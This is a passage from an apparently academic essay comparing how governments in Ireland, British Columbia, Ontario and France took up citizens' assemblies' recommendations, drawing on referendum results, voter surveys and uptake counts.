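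The proposals changed as they passed from the assembly to the committee and then to the government. The table compares the assembly's votes, the committee's conclusions and the government's plans. The conclusions come from the Oireachtas' summary, *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017), and the plans from de Londras's account.

| Issue | Citizens' Assembly | Parliamentary committee | Government |
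|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional text | Replace the article with an explicit power to legislate | Delete the article | Replace it with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion |
| Abortion on request | Yes (64%), most often with a 12-week limit | Yes, up to 12 weeks | Yes, up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait |
| Risk to the woman's health | Lawful (78%) | Lawful | Lawful only for a risk of serious harm, until the foetus could survive outside the womb |
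| Serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality | Lawful (80%) | Not lawful as a separate ground | Not included |
| Socio-economic reasons | Lawful (72%) | Not supported | Not included |

The last two recommendations had large majorities in the assembly, so politicians did not drop only the proposals that members had doubted most. About 31% of those voting chose the 12-week limit, the strictest of the three options, and another 33% wanted a later limit or none. On the constitutional text, however, the committee departed from the assembly's recommendation, and the government then moved back towards it.

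On 25 May 2018 voters approved the change by 1,429,981 votes to 723,632, or 66.4%, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. Parliament passed the abortion law that December. The case therefore belongs on two rungs of the ladder of uptake, because voters approved the assembly's constitutional recommendation but parliament only partly adopted its recommendations on the law.

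### Recommendations that stalled

Most of the two bodies' recommendations are not well known. In July 2018, David Farrell, the Convention's former research director, reviewed its ten topics on politicalreform.ie and found at least some progress on eight. The exceptions were economic, social and cultural rights, where the government had rejected the recommendations, and women's participation in politics, where it had made no apparent progress. But Farrell counted promises as progress. For example, the government had accepted a lower voting age and promised a referendum on it for 2015, but by the time of his review it had still only promised one.

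The government often missed the four-month deadline for responding to the Convention's reports. According to an official history by the Citizens' Assembly, the government responded to four of the reports only on 14 January 2016, more than a year and a half after the Convention finished. It accepted six recommendations for constitutional change but put just two of them to a referendum.

The second of these, a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, failed on the day that same-sex marriage passed. Voters rejected it by 1,412,602 to 520,898, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fifth Amendment of the Constitution*. Both proposals came from the same Convention and went to the same electorate, with a turnout of 60.5% for each, but same-sex marriage won 62% of the vote and the age proposal 27%. A recommendation from randomly selected citizens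 therefore cannot by itself explain why people voted for same-sex marriage.

Some delayed proposals were still adopted. Voters approved the Convention's proposal to remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution by 951,650 to 515,808 in October 2018, four years after the government's response, as referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-seventh Amendment of the Constitution* records. Most of the Convention's recommendations on reforming the Dáil took effect in 2016 through changes to the house's own rules, with no referendum and little public attention.

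The Citizens' Assembly considered four topics besides abortion. On three of them (the ageing population, the conduct of referendums and fixed-term parliaments), Farrell and colleagues found no government reaction by October 2018, although the resolution that set up the assembly had promised a response to every recommendation. The fourth, climate change, was taken up by a special parliamentary committee. In a doctoral thesis, *From Process to Outcomes*, Hamilton (2025) found that many of the 13 climate recommendations matched existing policy preferences, so their uptake is weak evidence of influence. Committee members also knew of flaws in the assembly's design, which affected their response to its more controversial proposals, including a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming that the committee did not adopt. The assembly had spent four days on climate change, compared with nine and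 a half on abortion.

Later assemblies dealt with biodiversity loss (2022–2023) and drug use (2023). The first recommended a referendum on constitutional protection for nature, and the second recommended that the state treat drug possession for personal use mainly as a health matter. According to The Journal, the coalition that took office in 2025 made no commitment to constitutional change in its programme for government, and almost every Irish referendum can be traced to such a commitment. The government has therefore not committed to the biodiversity referendum, or to giving citizens abroad a vote in presidential elections, which the Convention recommended and the 2020 programme promised. It is unclear how much of the biodiversity and drugs assemblies' other advice had become policy by late 2026.

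### The family and care referendums of 2024

Article 41.2 of the 1937 constitution recognises the support that a woman gives the state by her "life within the home". The Convention had recommended changing it. The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which reported in 2021, called for gender-neutral language that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. Law Library's *Examining the Recommendations* reports that 98.9% of members voted to extend the constitution's protection of family life beyond families based on marriage.

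A parliamentary committee, the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Gender Equality, then drafted amendments to carry out these recommendations and published them in its *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022). Up to this point, the process resembled the one for abortion. But on 7 December 2023 the government approved its own, different proposals and announced that it intended to hold the vote on 8 March 2024, according to the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024).

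Under the government's care amendment, the state would only "strive" to support care, The Journal noted, whereas the assembly had wanted an obligation. The amendment also covered only the care that family members give one another, leaving out care in the wider community. Some disability rights campaigners objected that it put the burden of care on private families. In the family amendment, the government proposed to recognise families founded on marriage or "other durable relationships" (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-ninth Amendment of the Constitution (The Family) Bill 2023*). CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage* criticises the departure from the assembly's terms and a schedule that left six weeks to explain the proposals to the public.

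The family amendment was rejected by 67.69% of voters and the care amendment by 73.93%. RTÉ (2024) reported that the second figure was the highest No vote in any Irish referendum. *Five lessons from the referendum defeats* (The Irish Times, 2024) concluded that governments should listen to citizens' assemblies. According to eolas Magazine, Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, said she would rerun the referendums with the assembly's wording if she became head of government.

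Evidence that this wording would have won is limited. The Electoral Commission's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025) reports interviews with 3,557 people leaving polling stations. Among those who voted No on care, 25% mentioned a lack of clarity or information, 16% saw no need for change and 12% had problems with the wording. Another 8% worried that the state would have less responsibility for care, the objection that the assembly's text would have addressed most directly. People who saw no need for change would probably have rejected that text too. The survey under-represented No voters, who seem to have refused interviews more often, so the true balance of reasons may differ.

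Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) gives an explanation that has little to do with assemblies. In 2015 and 2018 the constitution blocked specific reforms, so voters could see what a Yes vote would do. The 2024 amendments were more abstract. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Constitutional Confusion* also emphasises widespread uncertainty about why the changes were needed and what they would lead to. The assembly's care proposal would have created a firmer duty but might still have faced some of the same confusion.

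### Why governments acted on some proposals

The government's duty to respond cannot explain why some recommendations succeeded, because it applied equally to those that failed. It may have sped up the decision on same-sex marriage, which came almost exactly four months after parliament received the report. But a government faced no penalty for answering late or not at all, so a deadline of this kind helps ministers who already want to act and puts little pressure on the others.

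A parliamentary committee can turn a broad recommendation into a legal text and build support for it among the parties. Catherine Noone, who chaired the abortion committee, was able to say that a citizens' process and a politicians' process had both recommended constitutional change. Of the five topics before the 2016–18 assembly, the two that received special committees progressed further than the three that did not. However, parliament chose those two topics, so the committees may partly reflect politicians' existing interest in them. A committee also cannot bind a cabinet, as the care amendment showed. Same-sex marriage had no such committee, although the politicians in the Convention may have done some of the same work.

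Assemblies can also give politicians cover. A party leader who expects a proposal to split the party can let an assembly recommend it, then present the referendum as a response to citizens. Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil, the two large centre-right parties, both gave their members a free vote on abortion, and Fianna Fáil's leader supported a reform that most of the party's members of parliament opposed. A sceptical comment published with Farrell's review on politicalreform.ie suggests that the assemblies merely provided cover for referendums that junior coalition partners had demanded. The histories of the 2013 law and Zappone's conditions fit this view.

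Yet a demand for a referendum does not explain what the assembly and the committee recommended. The parties did not agree on abortion on request in 2016, but the 2018 law allowed it. De Londras, who was sceptical of the assembly beforehand, concludes that the referendum offered "more than what politics was willing to give" without the assembly. Abortion is therefore a difficult case for the sceptic's claim that authorities carry out only what they already wanted. Giving politicians political cover is also a kind of influence if they would otherwise have done less.

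Public opinion on abortion had moved long before the politicians did. Weekly attendance at mass fell from 90% in 1973 to 30% in a 2018 exit poll analysed in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020). Of those who attended at least weekly, 38% voted to change the abortion article, compared with 83% of everyone else. Support was 87% among voters under 25 and 30% among those over 75. In polls during 2018, Yes averaged 70% among people with a clear preference, slightly above the result, so the final campaign did not create the majority. These changes explain why the referendum passed, but Irish governments had known of the trend for years and avoided a vote.

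Assembly members and the electorate voted on different questions about abortion, so their similar results are weak evidence that an assembly can forecast a referendum. In the assembly, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, while 66% of voters supported letting parliament regulate abortion at all. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls the closeness of these figures "a striking correlation". In 2024, about a third of voters approved the government's wording for a wider constitutional definition of the family, although almost every assembly member had wanted to widen it. People who have studied a subject for months may reach conclusions that the public does not share, and a change of wording can widen the gap.

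De Londras sees activism as the main cause of the abortion referendum. Campaigners had worked against the amendment for decades, gained support in smaller parties and among independents, and made the subject hard to avoid at the 2016 election. *Reforming abortion law* (de Londras et al., 2018) adds the deaths and injuries that the law had caused and adverse decisions by international human rights bodies. Zappone had gone to court over the ban on same-sex marriage and helped to lead the campaign for the 2015 referendum before bargaining over abortion in 2016. On this view, the assembly mediated between activists and cautious politicians. It might not have existed without the activists, and it might have gotten them a broader proposal or shortened their wait.

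The 2024 defeats suggest that endorsements cannot replace such a movement. Almost all the parties in parliament and several prominent civil society groups supported the care amendment. But Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach (prime minister), admitted afterwards that the government had struggled to convince people that a referendum was needed.

### What voters knew about the assemblies

An assembly could also influence a referendum directly, if voters know about it and take its conclusions as a guide. Elkink and colleagues tested this with three true-or-false statements in the 2018 exit poll: that randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion, that only supporters of repeal had taken part, and that experts had informed the discussion. Among the 771 voters analysed, each additional correct answer was associated with about 41% higher odds of voting Yes, after adjusting for age, religion, party,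 attitude to abortion and other factors. When the researchers counted unanswered statements as wrong, the difference fell to about 20%. Trust in the assembly had no detectable link with the vote.

The combination is odd if voters were taking advice from the assembly, because advice should carry more weight with people who trust its source. Knowledge of the assembly may instead have been a sign of general interest in politics. Elkink and colleagues could not check this because the pollsters asked the political knowledge questions of a different part of the sample. One of the three statements is also a questionable measure of knowledge, because disliking the assembly's result might have led No voters to believe that only supporters of repeal took part.

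The 2024 survey found a similar pattern. About 47% of voters knew that there had been an assembly on gender equality. Awareness was higher among Yes voters than No voters, at 57% compared with 41% on the family amendment and 60% compared with 42% on the care amendment. But Yes voters were also more likely to say that they understood the issues well, so these figures too may reflect how closely people had followed the debate. A survey experiment, such as one that researchers have run in Ireland, can separate the effect of hearing about an assembly from existing differences between people who have and haven't heard of it. The 2024 figures are also harder to interpret because someone who knew and trusted the assembly could have voted No because the government had rewritten the assembly's proposal.

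## British Columbia: a recommendation most voters backed that did not become law

In May 2005, 57.69% of voters in British Columbia supported a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had recommended. The proposal failed because the province required 60%. When the government put the same system to a second vote in 2009, support fell to 39.09%. Surveys of voters from both referendums offer some evidence on whether people outside an assembly use its recommendation as a guide, which the Irish exit polls could not settle.

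The assembly followed two elections in which the parties' seats did not closely match their votes. British Columbia used first-past-the-post, in which each district has one seat and the candidate with the most votes wins it. In 1996 the left-leaning New Democratic Party (NDP) won a majority of seats with fewer votes than the Liberals, the main centre-right party. In 2001 the Liberals, led by Gordon Campbell, won 77 of the 79 seats with 57% of the vote. Their new government owed the size of its majority to the voting system, which they had promised in opposition to let randomly selected citizens review.

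### The assembly's year of work

Elections BC, the province's non-partisan election office, drew names at random from the voters list, with equal numbers of men and women in each district and a spread of ages. According to *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004), it sent 23,034 letters, 1,715 people replied positively, and 964 of them came to local meetings to hear what the work involved. Those who were eligible and still willing put their names in a hat, and staff drew one man and one woman from each district. None of the 158 people drawn were from the province's First Nations, so the government agreed to add two Aboriginal members, also chosen by lot. With the chair, Jack Blaney, the assembly had 161 members. Only one withdrew during the year, whereas Ireland's assembly on abortion had to replace members repeatedly.

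From January to March 2004, members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems from two political scientists, Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman. They used a textbook by David Farrell, who was later research director of Ireland's constitutional convention. In May and June, panels of members held 50 public hearings, which about 3,000 people attended. The assembly also received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn, members worked out two alternatives in detail and compared them.

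One alternative was the single transferable vote (STV). Each district has several seats, and voters rank the candidates. Any candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat, and votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If no remaining candidate reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those votes pass on too. The count continues until every seat is filled, and parties end up with seats roughly in proportion to their support. The other alternative, a mixed-member system, keeps single-seat districts and adds seats to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote.

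On 23 October 2004, members preferred STV to the mixed system by 123 to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post, and 146 to 7 to recommend their version of STV, called BC-STV. Most of those who had wanted the mixed system must have supported STV in the final vote. Members agreed almost unanimously on the need for change, though they had been less united on which system to adopt.

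### A majority below the threshold

The government had promised to put any new system the assembly recommended to a province-wide referendum. The assembly's terms required it to describe its model clearly and in detail, which left ministers little to redraft. The ballot asked whether the province should adopt BC-STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". If voters approved, the government would introduce legislation to allow the new system's use in the 2009 election, according to the assembly's *Improving Democracy in B.C.* (2004). Irish voters in 2024 did not get to vote on their assembly's own proposal.

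The result would bind the government only if the proposal met two thresholds, one province-wide and one for the districts. The figures below come from Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) and *Statement of Votes* (2010).

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid votes required | 60% | 60% |
| Share of valid votes for BC-STV | 57.69% | 39.09% |
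| Districts in which BC-STV needed a majority | 48 of 79 | 51 of 85 |
| Districts in which it won a majority | 77 | 8 |
| Thresholds met | One | Neither |

In 2005 the proposal easily met the district threshold, which prevented the cities from imposing a new system on the rest of the province, but it fell short of the 60% threshold. It needed three Yes votes for every two No votes and received about 2.7. The same result would have been enough in Ireland, where a simple majority decides, although the three successful Irish amendments each received more than 60%. BC-STV might still have lost under a simple majority rule, because its opponents would have had more reason to campaign hard than they did when they needed only just over 40% of the vote.

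Scholars disagree about why the threshold was so high. The legislature unanimously approved the conditions for a referendum before the assembly reported, so it could not have designed them to defeat STV in particular. But the governing party would have lost seats under almost any proportional system. Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, finds no compelling legal or historical precedent for the threshold and notes that many saw it as Campbell's concession to opponents of reform in the cabinet. Pilon also notes that the government spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on advertising and communication for the referendum. Other scholars, including Carty, doubt that the government meant the proposal to fail. A supermajority rule favors the existing system whatever the government intended.

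### The second vote

After the 2005 vote, the government acknowledged the strong support for reform and planned a second referendum, though it did not have to hold one. It argued that voters had lacked important information, a map of the districts under BC-STV, and asked a commission to draw one. It planned the referendum for November 2008, then moved it to the provincial election of 12 May 2009.

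Voters in 2009 could see maps of both systems at polling places, and Elections BC gave $500,000 each to a campaign for BC-STV and a campaign against it. The ballot question also changed, from a Yes or No on the assembly's recommendation to a choice between the existing system and the one "proposed by" the assembly. BC-STV received 623,420 of 1,594,770 valid votes, well short of even a simple majority.

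Better information does not explain the fall in support. Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009), in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, compared surveys from the two referendums. Awareness of the referendum rose from 56% to 66%, but voters knew only slightly more facts about STV, averaging 2.5 correct answers out of six in 2009. More than a third said they knew nothing about it. Support fell by less than five points among NDP and Green voters, but among Liberal voters it fell from about half to one in five. Liberals had become happier with single-party majority governments, and those who knew more about STV were no keener on it than those who knew less.

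The other large change was that the assembly's influence "all but evaporated". In 2005, people who knew about the assembly had been far more likely to vote Yes. By 2009 the assembly had been disbanded for more than four years, and voters decided mainly on what they thought of STV. Carty and colleagues could explain about two-thirds of the fall in support, and they suggest that the new ballot question may account for some of the rest.

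Pilon thinks party politics mattered more. In 2005 neither main party took an official position, and after two lopsided elections many voters were unsure where their party would stand in future. By 2009 the contest between the Liberals and the NDP had returned, and Liberal voters had more reason to protect a system that favoured their side. This explanation fits the pattern of the losses well, but the effect of party politics is hard to separate from that of the assembly's fading influence, because people may rely on an assembly most when their party gives them no guidance.

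A third referendum, in 2018, offered three other forms of proportional representation, and 61.30% of voters chose to keep first-past-the-post, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. Support for change was almost the same as in 2009. Perhaps about two-fifths of voters usually support reform, and the citizens' assembly helped win over the additional voters in 2005. But three results can't establish this, because the proposals and political circumstances differed each time.

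### Ordinary members as a trusted proxy

Pilon reports that in a poll taken days before the 2005 referendum, 66% of respondents said they knew nothing or very little about BC-STV, the voting system on the ballot. In a later survey, over half of No voters said they had voted No because they did not feel knowledgeable. Voting No is a cautious response to a proposal one does not understand, so the Yes majority needs an explanation.

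*Deliberation, information, and trust* (Cutler, Johnston and colleagues, 2009), a chapter in Mark Warren and Hilary Pearse's edited book on the assembly, *Designing Deliberative Democracy*, uses survey data to examine why people voted as they did. According to the summary in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015), many voters seem to have asked who was proposing the system instead of working out how it would function. About three-fifths of voters were what the chapter calls "distrustful populists", who wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves with the public interest in view. Those who believed this were more likely to vote Yes. A smaller, more educated group also wanted to know whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more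 likely to answer these questions favourably and to vote Yes.

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren called an institution that people can use in this way a trusted information proxy. Nobody has time to study every public question, so people rely on others for some of them. In Warren and Gastil's version of the theory, it is reasonable to trust someone on a question if that person's interests match one's own and the person is competent to judge. Politicians and lobbyists often know a subject well but look for evidence that supports their side, while ordinary citizens may have no side to defend but usually know too little. A mini-public is meant to be knowledgeable without having a side to defend. The lottery makes it unlikely that an organised interest controls the group, and months of study make the members competent.

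Voters can use a proxy's information to reach their own decision, or they can adopt its conclusion. Warren and Gastil think adopting the conclusion is more reasonable when members largely agree, as they did in British Columbia. Voters there could also check the assembly's work, because its meetings were open and its materials were online. Few people need to check, but the fact that anyone can gives others some grounds for trust.

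Lafont's objection to blind deference applies to a voter who adopts an assembly's conclusion. Warren and Gastil reply that deciding to trust is a judgement, which people can make well or badly. On this view, a voter who asks how members were chosen and what they did is exercising judgement, even without understanding vote transfers. Ballangé (2024) sets stricter conditions. Deliberations should be open to the public throughout, and members should be able to justify their conclusions to people who took no part. The British Columbia assembly met the first condition better than the second, because it disbanded when it reported in December 2004. Former members continued to give talks and campaign, but they had little money.

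The theory matters for simulated publics because it distinguishes a correct conclusion from a credible source. A language model might correctly predict an assembly's conclusion, but the populists in the 2005 survey were concerned with the people behind the proposal. Persona agents have no interests of their own in the outcome, so voters would have to consider the interests of whoever built and ran the simulation.

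The survey evidence has a similar weakness to the Irish polls. In *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, French (2012) points out that people who already disliked the voting system may have paid more attention to the assembly. Their dissatisfaction would then explain both their knowledge and their Yes vote. The link between knowledge and voting Yes disappeared in 2009, which is some evidence against this explanation, since critics of the system presumably still followed the subject. But it could also mean that the link depended on conditions specific to 2005.

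An experiment from Oregon gives firmer evidence that a mini-public can change votes. In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly selected voters spent five days on a ballot measure to impose minimum prison sentences, then voted 21 to 3 against it. Warren and Gastil report an online experiment in which about two-thirds of voters who did not see the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who read it. The statement contained findings and arguments as well as the panel's vote, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from trust in the panel. Studies of how similar people feel to an assembly's members test the effect of trust more directly.

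French also doubts that members remain ordinary. By the time of the public hearings, they knew far more about electoral systems than most of the people who addressed them. Most speakers who proposed a system wanted a mixed-member one, but the assembly chose STV. Learning makes members competent, but it also makes them less like the people they represent. French adds that members may have absorbed some of their teachers' assumptions, since the first lecture contrasted "adversarial" politics with a more consensual kind. Voters who trusted the assembly because its members were ordinary were therefore relying partly on the academics who taught them.

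### Ontario's assembly and its defeat

Ontario copied the design closely. Its assembly had 104 members, who began learning about electoral systems in the autumn of 2006 and recommended a mixed-member system in 2007. The government held the referendum it had promised, with the same double threshold as British Columbia. French reports that the proposal won 37% of the vote, so it would have lost even under a simple majority rule.

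Few voters knew much about the assembly or its proposal. In *When Citizens Decide* (2011), Patrick Fournier and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 2005 study, compared the two Canadian assemblies with a Dutch one. They concluded that lack of information was a central reason for the referendum defeats. When they simulated how people would have voted if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed minority, support for the assemblies' proposals rose considerably. French's objection about cause and effect applies here too, because giving people information would not necessarily give them the views of those who had sought it out.

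The comparison with British Columbia suggests that voters' awareness of an assembly matters, since a proxy they have not heard of cannot guide them. But Ontario's voters also had less reason to want reform, because their province had not had elections as strange as British Columbia's in 1996 and 2001. Fournier and colleagues came to see this as important, and call an assembly a "last resort", best used when people widely agree that there is a problem and politicians have failed to solve it. Ballangé (2025) similarly argues in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* that mini-publics depend on people's existing confidence in the wider system that sets them up and responds to them.

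One province's assembly chose STV and the other's chose a mixed system. This also undermines a strong version of the proxy theory, in which an assembly reaches the conclusion that any well-informed sample of the public would reach. Fournier and colleagues explain that the members valued different objectives. That may reflect real differences between the provinces, but nobody convened a second assembly in either province to find out.

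### A guaranteed hearing without a guaranteed result

Campbell's government promised to put the assembly's proposal to voters, and it did so on a date fixed in advance and in the assembly's own terms. It kept this promise even though it had done very well under the existing electoral system. This is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's view that authorities take forward only the recommendations they already wanted. An advance commitment can get an unwelcome proposal onto the ballot, whereas an open-ended duty to respond might have produced only a polite reply.

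Because the referendum put a single, finished proposal to voters, politicians could not easily cherry-pick from it, but they still controlled the threshold, the publicity budget and, in 2009, the wording of the question. A promise to hold a vote is therefore much weaker if the authority can set those terms later. In British Columbia, the thresholds were at least public before the assembly reported, and Elections BC, which counted the votes, was independent of the government.

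To guarantee a result, the government would have had to enact whatever the assembly recommended, giving 160 unelected people the power to change how everyone else voted. Even a simple-majority referendum would have left the decision with the electorate, which decisively rejected the proposal in 2009. The 2005 outcome is more troubling because the old system survived with 42.31% support, although the assembly and most voters wanted to replace it.

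## France: the climate convention and the promise to pass on its proposals unfiltered

France's first national citizens' convention, on climate, produced 149 proposals in 2019–2020, and by most counts the state carried out between a tenth and a fifth of them unaltered. The second, on the end of life, met in 2022 and 2023 and had one main question to answer. In 2026 parliament legalised assisted dying, as most of the convention's members had wanted.

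### A convention called after a tax revolt

In November 2018 protesters in yellow high-visibility vests began occupying roundabouts across France and gathering every Saturday. They objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, a cut in the speed limit on mainly rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h, and tax cuts that benefited the rich. President Emmanuel Macron's government responded with a "Grand National Debate", which included 10,000 local meetings and 18 regional conferences of randomly selected citizens. An activist group called the Gilets Citoyens (citizen vests) wanted a citizens' assembly as well, and in April 2019 Macron announced one on climate.

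The fullest account is *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, by Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who sat in on the sessions. Macron promised that the members' measures would go "without filter" (*sans filtre*) to a referendum, to parliament or into government regulations. In return, he asked members for texts that the state could use immediately. In a letter of July 2019, the prime minister set them the task of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". France had already adopted the 40% target under the Paris Agreement, so members were choosing how to reach it and who should bear the cost.

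Recruiters reached 11,400 people from 300,000 randomly generated telephone numbers. They selected 190 of those willing to take part, using quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and occupation. The convention nominally had 150 members, but 159 people count as official participants because some left and others joined. Recruiters set no quota for attitudes to climate change. Members had general political views close to the public's, but were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people.

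### Citizens, experts and lawyers

In his letter, the prime minister called the process "co-construction" but did not explain who would construct what with whom. Members worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Between sessions, facilitators compiled each group's ideas, a panel of 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers rewrote them as legal text. Members then revised these texts at the next session. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly with a legal team of this kind. In an online session during the COVID-19 lockdown, members could reject the lawyers' wording, and they rejected five of 95 texts.

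The professionals who helped the members appear to have shaped some of the proposals. Of 63 members who answered a survey at the last working session, 27 said that invited experts had proposed measures they had not thought of, and 16 said the same of the technical and legal advisers. Giraudet and colleagues saw a strong expert influence on the building measures, but much less on the proposed motorway speed limit or the rules for the food industry. The organising committee probably had more influence than any expert, because it divided the work by how people use energy. This left nuclear power, and energy supply in general, largely undiscussed.

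Members could also overrule the organisers. The government may have hoped they would give it political cover for the carbon tax, which had started the protests, but they refused. In the first session, 72 of 136 survey respondents supported a higher carbon tax. But in the second, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists discussing it and said they were not there to make up for the government's failings. One cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The convention did not take up the tax again, and at the final vote 57% supported waiting five years before discussing any increase.

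In June 2020 members voted on 44 blocks of related measures and approved 43, which contained 149 measures. The block they rejected proposed a 28-hour working week. Lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h passed with 60%, and every other successful block won at least 85%. Voting by block inflated these majorities, because members could vote against one measure only by rejecting its whole block. The technical advisers estimated that the package would cost around €6 billion a year. They gave only rough ratings of each block's effect on emissions, and nobody calculated whether the package would meet the 40% target.

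Members could also ask for a referendum on their proposals, but majorities of 60% to 80% declined to request one for their ordinary legislative measures. Some argued that voters would be less informed than the members, others that people would vote for or against Macron, and many dreaded having to campaign. They did ask for referendums on two changes to the constitution and on a new crime of "ecocide", meaning grave damage to the environment. But a constitutional referendum was harder to get, because both houses of parliament would first have to agree to it.

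### From 149 proposals to the 2021 law

A week after the vote, Macron received the members at the Elysée Palace and promised to support 146 of the 149 proposals. He used what he called "jokers" to reject the other three. One would have changed the preamble of the constitution in a way he thought might place nature above individual liberties. Another was a 4% tax on company dividends, which he said would harm French competitiveness. The third was the motorway speed limit, which he compared to his own earlier mistake on rural roads.

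Sources disagree about whether these exceptions broke Macron's promise. Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, says he had reserved them for himself, while Giraudet and colleagues count them as his first default. They also count a second default that affected far more of the package, because the government reworked the proposals before sending them to parliament. Macron had promised only to pass the proposals on unfiltered, and the prime minister had told members at their first meeting that they could not bypass parliament. Macron would have kept his promise even if parliament had received the original texts and rejected them all, so the number of proposals adopted does not measure whether he kept it.

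The proposals often lost their compulsory element. Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental organisations, checked the transport measures that December. Members had asked for €200 million a year for cycling, but the budget provided less, and parliament rejected amendments to raise it. They had also wanted to require some cities to reserve motorway lanes for shared vehicles and public transport, but the government did not adopt this requirement. The Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2021) compared its advertising measure with the bill and found a similar change. Members wanted to ban advertisements for products above a certain level of environmental harm. The bill instead provided for criteria to identify the worst products in each category, so that consumers could be informed.

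These examples fit a wider pattern. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government favoured recommendations based on incentives over those based on regulation, and responded more to detailed recommendations. Making the proposals precise may therefore have helped even where ministries discarded the lawyers' wording.

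Meanwhile, industry groups lobbied the ministries and parliament. It is difficult to say how much this lobbying changed, because ministers had their own reasons to avoid new obligations so soon after the yellow vest protests. *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies* (Galván Labrador and Zografos, 2024) points out that few researchers have traced how proposals from climate assemblies are diluted or rejected.

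The government presented its bill on 10 February 2021. Its own impact study estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, thought the true figure was lower. Members of the National Assembly, the lower house, proposed more than 7,000 amendments. The two houses agreed on the Climate and Resilience Law on 20 July 2021, but critics thought it too weak. Macron had also accepted one constitutional referendum, on adding environmental protection to Article 1, but had to abandon it because the Senate would not agree to the text. Verfassungsblog noted that the law and the referendum were meant to be the convention's most visible results.

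### Why the totals differ

The limit on domestic flights shows that people can agree on the facts about a proposal and still classify it differently. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. Article 145 of the 2021 law limited the ban to routes that a train can cover in under two and a half hours. The ban then needed a decree, which the government published on 23 May 2023 (Service-Public.fr, *Certain short-term domestic flights canceled*, 2023).

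The decree narrowed the ban again. La Grande Conversation's *Le rail contre l'avion ou comment un décret peut stériliser une loi* (2023) lists five conditions for a rail link to count as a substitute. The journey must take less than two and a half hours, serve the same cities as the airports, and involve no change of train. The trains must also be frequent enough and run at satisfactory times. Voyages d'Affaires' *Ban on short flights* describes two exceptions: connecting flights were in practice outside the ban, and Paris's main hub, Charles de Gaulle, was outside it for the time being. Macron called the ban a "kept promise", but The Connexion's *Is France really respecting the ban on short domestic flights* (2023) pointed out that, because of the exceptions, it affected few flights.

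This proposal was one of the 146 that Macron supported in 2020, so a count of accepted proposals would have included it three years before the decree. A count of measures adopted as written would leave it out, because the adopted time limit is much shorter than the one proposed. On the ladder of uptake it belongs with partial or modified adoption, though someone looking at the number of flights removed might reasonably call it a rejection. The result also depends on when the count is made, since there was no ban in June 2021 but by 2025 there had been one for two years. It could change again, because the law requires an evaluation after three years, as the European Commission noted when it approved the scheme.

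Similar choices arise for most of the other proposals, and the published totals differ accordingly.

| Count | As proposed | Modified or partial | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron's promises of support, June 2020 | 98% | – | 2% |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4, after the legislative process | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The first row records promises, and the others record researchers' and analysts' assessments of the outcomes. The early count is from *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021), written while the bill was still before parliament. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, two activists for democratic renewal, found that the state had effectively implemented 15 proposals, or about 10%.

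These later counts are fairly close on how much the state adopted unaltered, but they differ far more on the rest. Courant classed over half the proposals as rejected, while Carbone 4 found that only 26 of the 149 were left out completely. Timing may explain some of the gap, but the bill's main provisions were already public when Courant wrote, so the two probably also disagreed about how weak a measure can become before it counts as rejected. Uptake figures of 71% and 10% can both defensibly describe the same policy record.

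The authors' sympathy for assemblies doesn't explain the differences between their totals well. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the 2025 study, and Graham Smith, one of its authors, coordinates a network that supports climate assemblies. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Smith says the convention had more impact than most commentators believe. But Bourdeaud and Ollivier also favour assemblies, and their total is one of the lowest.

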